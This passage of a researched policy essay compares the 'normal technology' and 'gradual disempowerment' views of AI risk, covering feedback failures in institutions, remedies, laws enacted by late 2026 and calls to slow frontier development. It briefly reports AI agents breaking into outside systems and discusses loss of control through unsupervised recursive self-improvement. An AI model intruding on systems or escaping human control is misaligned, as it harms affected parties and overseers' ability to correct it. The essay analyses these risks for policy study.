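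Research on rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other natural resources, has consistently found that their governments are less accountable than those that depend on broad taxation. This supports the claim that a state's need for its people's money helps keep it accountable. It is weaker evidence that a loss of accountability would be permanent, because rentier states still need their people for many other things.

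### Seven ways to break the feedback

Institutions cannot correct harm unless they learn of it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. Citizens send demands and information by voting, protesting, complaining or going to court. Institutions process these into decisions. They then report the decisions back in a form that citizens can understand and contest, and citizens respond. The draft identifies seven points at which AI could damage the loop. Its model is conceptual, with no equations or estimates of how large the effects would be.

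| Failure | What happens | Would better-aligned AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of ideas in public debate narrows | No, current alignment methods help to cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that aim to please make each user's views harder to revise | Partly, though training for user satisfaction helps to cause it |
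| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible submissions overwhelm the officials who must read them | No |
| Epistemic flood | People can produce political content faster than anyone can check it | Only the most blatant fakes |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably establish why a system made a decision | Partly |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI also import its developer's values | No, it happens when alignment works as the developer intends |
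| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on whoever controls AI | No |

The third failure has already happened without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, people can write such requests with almost no effort. If an agency responds by charging fees or complicating its forms, it will receive fewer requests, but it will also hear less from people with little money or time. If it uses AI to sort the requests, the sorting system will affect whose requests get attention.

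Unauditable authority makes the next step, challenging a decision, harder. A court can question an official under oath about why she refused a benefit, but there is no reliable way yet to confirm that the reasoning an AI system displays is what produced its answer. A system may also decide millions of cases, far more than an appeals office could review, and its supplier may refuse to disclose how it works, citing trade secrecy.

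Most of these failures do not require AI that can replace people in nearly every role, though the permanent loss that Kulveit's group describes does. If the loop breaks much earlier, a society could lose its ability to notice and repair the damage while most people still had jobs. By the time AI could replace them, the institutions that might have responded would already be weak. Country B in the invented example has this problem.

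The evidence that AI has already broken the loop is much weaker. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think all seven failures are visible today to varying degrees, but their cases mostly show that institutions are vulnerable. In January 2024, calls imitating Joe Biden urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The burden fell mainly on investigators in several states, who had to trace the calls, but they succeeded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also concede in their draft that earlier fears about "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show people only what they agree with, were overstated.

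One of the draft's examples is a case of fast correction, with help from the technology that caused the harm. When fake advertisements using the faces of public figures spread on Taiwanese social media in 2024, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals on the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for unsolicited fakes, parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The case was favourable because the victims were famous, the harm was easy to see and few people would defend it, none of which is true of a slow loss of bargaining power.

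Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the objection that societies will adapt by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that the time for adjustment may shrink from decades to years. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this reply because they expect AI to spread over decades. The other reply, from Acemoglu, is that AI may concentrate economic gains in a way that erodes the political and organisational capacity needed to correct the damage. This argument doesn't depend on speed, so Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite his work on inequality, have more reason to take it seriously.

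### Is the harm existential or "extremely serious"?

Part of the disagreement about severity is factual. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI will weaken institutions in many of these ways as long as people can still recover. They have not made a case that recovery will remain possible in the long run. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* accepts that parts of their framework may eventually need revising, but says no one can usefully anticipate this. Kapoor and Narayanan also don't think present institutions are in good condition, and complain of "sclerosis" in the US federal government.

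Jedlička's argument about divergence is probably the best factual reason to think recovery would remain possible. If one large region kept people necessary, the loss would not be global, and other countries would have an example to copy. Kulveit's group would expect that region to fall behind its rivals and come under pressure to follow them. The outcome would depend on how far it fell behind and whether its rivals could then force it to change. A region that grew a little more slowly might hold out indefinitely, but one that could no longer defend itself probably couldn't.

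Another part of the disagreement is about definition. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while the economy increasingly serves the purposes of AI systems. Even if nobody's standard of living fell below today's, they would call this "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct resources to ends they chose. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept every fact about such a world and still call it "extremely serious" rather than "existential", if they reserve the second term, which their essay does not define, for extinction or collapse. The choice of term also depends on values, since someone who cares mainly about comfort would find this world easier to accept than someone who cares about self-government.

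The label matters most to people who rank risks by multiplying how bad each outcome is by its probability. If an existential catastrophe also means the loss of all the future people who might have lived, even a tiny probability of one can outweigh everything else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI because they regard the probabilities as only personal judgements.

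*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates launder speculation "through pseudo-quantification". It acknowledges that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, because by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. But it adds that governments have to set priorities and, for example, do not spend much on the risk of alien invasion.

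Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits people would forgo under a restriction either, and a restriction might even increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it is unclear how a cost-benefit calculation could account for breaking that principle.

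Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on the probabilities essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that if forecasts about AI are unreliable, the two authors cannot be confident that restrictions would make matters worse. The same point applies to their claim that the slow harms are "unlikely to be existential". "Unlikely" is a judgement of probability even without a number, and past cases support it no better than they would support an estimate of 10%. The objection does not affect their moral argument, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, whatever the probabilities are.

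The objection to probabilities also has limited force against the structural view. It counts against Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of disaster by 2100, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and mechanisms and gives no overall probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for their own predictions in much the same way.

### Is gradual disempowerment a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when research might show that it was zero all along, as further measurements did for the asteroid in their example. They use the term for catastrophic misalignment but not for gradual disempowerment, so what follows applies their test to it.

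Much of what Kulveit's group describes is not speculative. Some workers have already lost bargaining power to machines, and governments that need their citizens less tend to listen to them less. These risks are clearly above zero. Research cannot eliminate them, but it can show how large they are.

The permanent loss, by contrast, requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role. If that turns out to be impossible, or if people always remain cheaper at enough important tasks, the risk of permanent loss by this route is zero. Like uncertainty about an asteroid strike, this uncertainty could be reduced with evidence, in this case from experiments and economic data. It is harder to study whether institutions would keep serving people they did not need. Institutions have always depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues observe of this dependence that "we have never seen its absence".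 Oil states and declining aristocracies are only partial substitutes for that missing evidence.

The rest of the uncertainty is like the uncertainty about nuclear war, because it concerns events that no research today can settle. Even if AI could replace everyone, the outcome would still depend on how people voted, whether a strike succeeded and which government won an arms race. Gradual disempowerment is therefore partly speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Its early stages are not speculative, and its final stage depends both on facts that research might establish and on choices that nobody has made yet.

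*AI as Normal Technology* calls for research into speculative risks before burdensome restrictions. One problem with applying this to the final stage of gradual disempowerment is that the clearest evidence that people could no longer reverse their loss of power would be a determined attempt at reform that failed. Astronomers, by contrast, could track the asteroid that might have hit Earth in 2032 for years beforehand, and would have known whether it would hit while there was still time to act. Smaller failures of reform could come earlier in gradual disempowerment. For instance, governments that automated their tax and police services might become steadily slower to respond to voters than similar governments that did not. Researchers could look for that pattern while most officials still had their jobs.

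## Spreading AI or restricting it: the dispute over remedies

If a government learned that it was becoming less responsive to its voters, the two views would support partly opposite remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor usually want to make AI more widely available, so that nobody gains too much power by controlling it. Kulveit's group wants to limit what AI may do, so that institutions keep needing people. If a government tried both, one policy might undo the other.

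### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who may build or obtain powerful AI. Such measures include export controls on chips, licences for companies that build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Some of the objections to nonproliferation in "AI as Normal Technology" are practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so governments would have to watch more and more computers to enforce a limit. Criminals would ignore licensing rules. A country that relied on keeping powerful models in a few hands would also be badly prepared for a leak. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff have the access needed to study those models in depth.

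Their other objection is that restricting AI would concentrate power. Someone who fears a superintelligence has reason to want few builders, because a government can supervise five laboratories more easily than five thousand. But everyone else would then depend on those five, and officials could decide who got a licence. If no superintelligence ever came, society would have given up competition for a system of central control that companies and politicians could use for their own ends. The restrictions would have worsened inequality and the concentration of power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important than the risk of superintelligence.

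Conversely, releasing open-weight models reduces concentration but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that policymakers can settle the dispute by compromise.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the wish to centralise control affects how developers design AI. A developer who does not trust users may leave safety decisions to the model and give it more information to base them on, such as a user's search history. This gives the model more autonomy and access, which anyone afraid of a superintelligence should want to avoid. This is a good objection to such designs, but a government could limit the number of companies that build powerful models without requiring those designs.

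Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds capacity, for example by bringing technical experts into government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information. The third provides defences such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harm, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor call these three groups "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops. The fourth includes open-weight releases, competition between AI companies, and several regulators instead of one. These would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

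### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan identify three features that make an intervention extraordinary.

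1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect and not harm that has occurred.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and regard export controls on chips as modest. Compulsory approval of each new model would be much more extraordinary.

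Opponents of restriction fear that governments would keep tightening controls on AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect that each control would leak and officials would ask for a stronger one. They want supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. A narrower version eventually passed. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

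Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is cybersecurity. After the first worms spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired faults faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders gained most from these tools, partly because they could examine their own systems more deeply than attackers could. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are at real risk now, and want them to use AI to find their weaknesses.

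They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make a dangerous compound with AI's help to see which safeguards fail.

The three marks fit these cases better than the slow harms. A company that sells a model to a future terrorist is not directly responsible for the attack, but an employer that replaces its staff, or a ministry that automates benefits decisions, causes the effect itself. A law limiting such automation would lack the second mark, and if a legislature passed it in the usual way, it would also lack the third. It would still be partly precautionary, since nobody has yet seen a permanent loss of human influence. By Kapoor and Narayanan's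 own test, much of what Kulveit's group proposes would be fairly ordinary legislation.

### When ordinary government works badly

Resilience requires a legislature to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and warnings to reach thousands of schools and hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They blame the procedures and ways to block decisions that the United States has added over decades. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting because the president can do it unilaterally. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, on which the two camps agree. In earlier World Bank slides, Narayanan had summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

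The admission weakens the case for resilience over nonproliferation. "AI as Normal Technology" judges nonproliferation by how it would work in practice, with leaks, evasion and growing demands on governments. Judging resilience the same way would mean asking what a gridlocked Congress would deliver.

Their best reply is that partial resilience still helps. If half the country's hospitals repair their software, those hospitals are safer, whereas a ban on a dangerous model can fail if a single copy leaks. Also, many of the people who improve cybersecurity work outside government and have their own reasons to act. A bank that loses money to hackers will pay to stop them even if Congress does nothing.

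This reply is much weaker for inequality or the decline of the press. No company has a comparable incentive to keep a local newspaper open or to compensate workers laid off by another firm. Redistribution, public funding for journalism and stronger safety nets all need legislation, so weak government most hinders the remedies for the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest.

It also affects how severe those harms are likely to be, since a government that cannot pass measures both camps support will repair damage slowly. But the procedures and veto points that Narayanan and Kapoor describe built up over decades, mostly before modern AI, so they are not evidence that AI is weakening the capacity for repair. State governments can also act. Narayanan and Kapoor counted 700 AI-related bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed.

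The admission does not undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that adoption will be slow and that controlling AI will become part of people's work, because neither claim depends on an efficient Congress. It also does little to support the structural-risk view, whose proposed remedies require even more of governments.

### Keeping people influential

Kulveit's group proposes four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure how much influence people have. Researchers could track AI's share of the economy and of corporate decisions, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, what proportion of popular films, books and news people still make, and how many people have close relationships with AI. They should also look for signs that a loss of human influence in one domain is speeding up its loss in another.

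Governments could then limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue AI generates. The group admits that these limits would probably be mostly stopgaps. Each gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more value it gives up, the greater the incentive to get around it. If one country accepted such limits alone, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had lost the most influence, so the policy depends on international agreement.

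The group also suggests measures that would strengthen people directly: faster and more representative democratic processes, a requirement that people be able to understand AI systems or their outputs in areas such as law, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast for that person to follow. It does not think more voting would be enough, because direct democracy would leave the state more exposed to a culture AI had already changed.

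Finally, the group wants research into "ecosystem alignment", or how whole societies of people and machines can keep serving human interests. This is more a research programme than a remedy, and the group acknowledges that nobody has a compelling picture of how society could include highly capable AI while people kept meaningful influence.

Kasirzadeh calls for governments to fundamentally rethink how they handle existential risk from AI, and her proposals for locating and monitoring critical thresholds would support that. Her argument also implies that a regulator who reduces discrimination or surveillance is also working on existential risk, because those harms help bring about the collapse she fears.

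On remedies, Kasirzadeh is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than Kulveit's group is. The collapse she describes happens because repeated harm has worn down society's resilience, so rebuilding resilience addresses the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition of resilience as the capacity to experience shocks while keeping essentially the same functions. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit's group describes involves no shock, and the functions continue, often more efficiently than before. An automated tax office that never failed could count as resilient by this definition even as taxpayers lost their influence over it.

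### Does wide availability displace people?

Wider access to AI reduces concentration, but it also strengthens the competition that worries Kulveit's group. An invented example with arbitrary numbers shows how both sides could be right.

A clerk costs £20 per document, and AI can do the same work for £2 of computing. A firm that switches must also reorganise its work, which costs between nothing and £30 a document, spread evenly across firms. It switches if the price of the AI plus the cost of reorganising is less than £20. A single supplier would make the most money by charging £11, while competing suppliers would push the price down to £2. Later, reorganising becomes easier and costs no firm more than £9.

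| | Price | Work that AI takes over | Supplier's profit per 100 documents | Tax revenue per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early: reorganising costs up to £30** | | | | |
| One supplier | £11 | 30% | £270 | £0 |
| Many suppliers | £2 | 60% | £0 | £0 |
| Many suppliers and a £9 tax | £11 | 30% | £0 | £270 |
| **Later: reorganising costs up to £9** | | | | |
| One supplier | £11 | 100% | £900 | £0 |
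| Many suppliers | £2 | 100% | £0 | £0 |
| Many suppliers and a £9 tax | £11 | 100% | £0 | £900 |

At first, wide availability doubles the number of clerks who lose their work, as Kulveit's group would expect. But the monopoly protects clerks only until reorganising becomes cheap. AI then does all the work anyway, and the single supplier collects £900 per 100 documents. Restricting who may sell AI is therefore a poor way to keep people necessary, and it produces the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

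A tax on each automated document causes the same delay without a monopoly, and the money goes to the public. A government could encourage competition between suppliers and use taxes to influence how fast firms replace people. But the tax would have to keep rising, from £9 to about £15 to hold automation at 30% in the later period, and firms would have a stronger reason to move the work to a country without one. The state would also come to depend on automation for revenue, which Kulveit's group regards as a danger in itself.

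A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers makes no purchase that the government can easily tax. Promoting open-weight models, the policy that does most against concentration, therefore weakens one of the better tools against displacement. Officials could tax chips, electricity or profits instead, but these measure automation less precisely.

Narayanan and Kapoor might not want the tax to slow adoption at all. They would probably see the cheaper documents as a benefit and expect the clerks to move to other tasks, with compensation for those who lost out. Kulveit's group would ask what happens when AI can do the other tasks too. The two sides disagree about availability largely because they disagree about whether people will stay necessary.

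Giving ordinary people powerful AI of their own is less divisive. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it as a defence against monopolies and attackers, and Kulveit's group proposes AI delegates that would depend on people having it. Duvenaud fears that governments will ban assistants fully loyal to their users, and open-weight models would make such a ban harder to enforce.

### Measures that both sides could support

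Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency among the policies that help however AI develops. But rules requiring developers to disclose how they test their models would tell Kulveit's group little, because the group needs to know how employers and public bodies use those models. A public register could record how many benefits decisions each agency makes without an official's review. It would also suit Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to monitor how people use AI and treat gathering evidence as a policy goal.

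Audits usually check whether a system does what its owner intends, but they could also test whether an office can do its work for a month with the system switched off. This drill would show whether one supplier's failure could stop the service, which concerns Narayanan and Kapoor, and whether the staff could still take the work back, which concerns Kulveit's group. A company under competitive pressure would be unlikely to pay for such a drill unless a law required it.

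A safe harbour, which legally protects researchers who probe AI systems without the company's permission, restricts almost nobody and could benefit both sides. It would do less about slow harms than about faulty products, because an outsider can test a chatbot from home but can't see how a ministry uses the software it has bought.

Both sides also want to keep AI from making critical decisions on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor signed the 2025 joint statement saying so, but they disagree with many lawmakers about how to write the rule. They object to laws that divide decisions into fully automated ones and all others, because such laws discourage forms of oversight in between. They also think it may be a mistake to label whole fields such as insurance, benefits and hiring "high-risk", because reading a scanned form is much less dangerous than refusing a claim. A rule about particular acts,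 such as refusing a benefit or ordering an arrest, could satisfy both them and Kulveit's group, provided that the official in charge still knew enough to overrule the AI.

### What governments had enacted by late 2026

State lawmakers have adopted some of these measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require an outside audit. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect the same month, bars employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring, promotion or dismissal and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

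The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce "systemic risks". Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

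| Measure | Who has to act | Binding? | Systemic harms on the normal-technology list that it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Large AI developers | Yes | None directly |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model providers | Yes | Possibly several, if a model threatens rights or society on a large scale |
| Illinois employment law | Employers | Yes | Bias and discrimination |
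| White House accord | Six companies | No | None directly |

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost everything described in the papers on structural risk. It covers only a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out harm that builds up over twenty years, however large the total.

The EU's definition is broader and includes negative effects on "society as a whole". But the code of practice that helps companies comply requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. All of these except manipulation are catastrophic risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider less important than systemic ones.

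Another part of the EU law, closer to the structural concerns, classes some AI used for hiring, benefits and policing as high-risk and requires human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise this sort of category, but Kulveit's group could welcome it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

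None of the four measures in the table deals with job losses, inequality, the decline of the free press or the market power of AI companies. Governments can address those through taxes, labour law and competition law, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them to do with a normal technology. The measures also do not require anyone to record how far an institution still depends on people, so a government could comply with all four without noticing that it was becoming less dependent on people.

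### The calls to slow down

While legislators worked on these rules, some people who build AI asked for a slower pace. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he proposed evaluators inside every leading laboratory, an antitrust exemption so that companies in democratic countries could agree on limits, and an attempt to coordinate with China.

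Amodei went further on 30 November. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for such waits. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his legislative proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states.

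Others wanted much stronger restrictions. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Its supporters argue that the extra time would reduce job losses and the concentration of power. On 1 December, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to give governments time to negotiate an international deal.

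Slowing frontier AI development would do little about harms from the AI that already exists. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS in *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. They could keep automating clerical work or monitoring staff during a pause. A slowdown could do more about the permanent disempowerment that Kulveit's group warns of, because it would postpone the much more capable AI such disempowerment requires. The delay would help only if governments used it to strengthen people's influence.

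Delay could also increase concentration. An antitrust exemption would let the largest companies agree on how fast to compete, and Mikhailov expects a slowdown to invite regulation that would hurt cheaper open-weight rivals. The media scholar Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that monitoring works in banking because governments can impose serious penalties, and that the White House accord has none.

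Competition makes voluntary restraint difficult in any case. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI rule that lets the company relax its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. The rule supports the structural account of how competition weakens safeguards, although Anthropic's delay shows that companies sometimes accept a disadvantage.

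Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have answered Amodei's essay directly. The closest thing to a response is Narayanan's September note on a chart in which Anthropic rated how far its models had automated its AI research. He doubted that the chart meant a sudden acceleration was near. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them with the work between tasks, which is harder to define but still essential. He called this human bottleneck "a good thing" because it gives people enough points in the process to exercise control.

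Narayanan made an exception for recursive self-improvement that runs without people involved. He wrote that human control could break down there, and he considered it a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Amodei, a leading advocate of pacing, aims his waiting period at the same process, so the two are unexpectedly close on this point.

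Enforcing such a rule would be hard. The New Indian Express article contrasts it with nuclear arms control, where satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes, though inspectors inside the companies could see the difference. According to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research has also asked for reports to government on how much of their AI development companies have automated.

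Narayanan's proposal fits awkwardly with the three marks in the May essay. A limit on self-improving AI would restrict companies because of expected harm, before any has occurred, so it would be extraordinary in at least that respect. His justification is close to the structural one, since he would use the law to keep people in a process because their presence preserves control. Kulveit's group asks for the same protection in tax offices, courts and large companies. Narayanan could answer that those institutions will keep enough people without such a law, but the group disputes that forecast.
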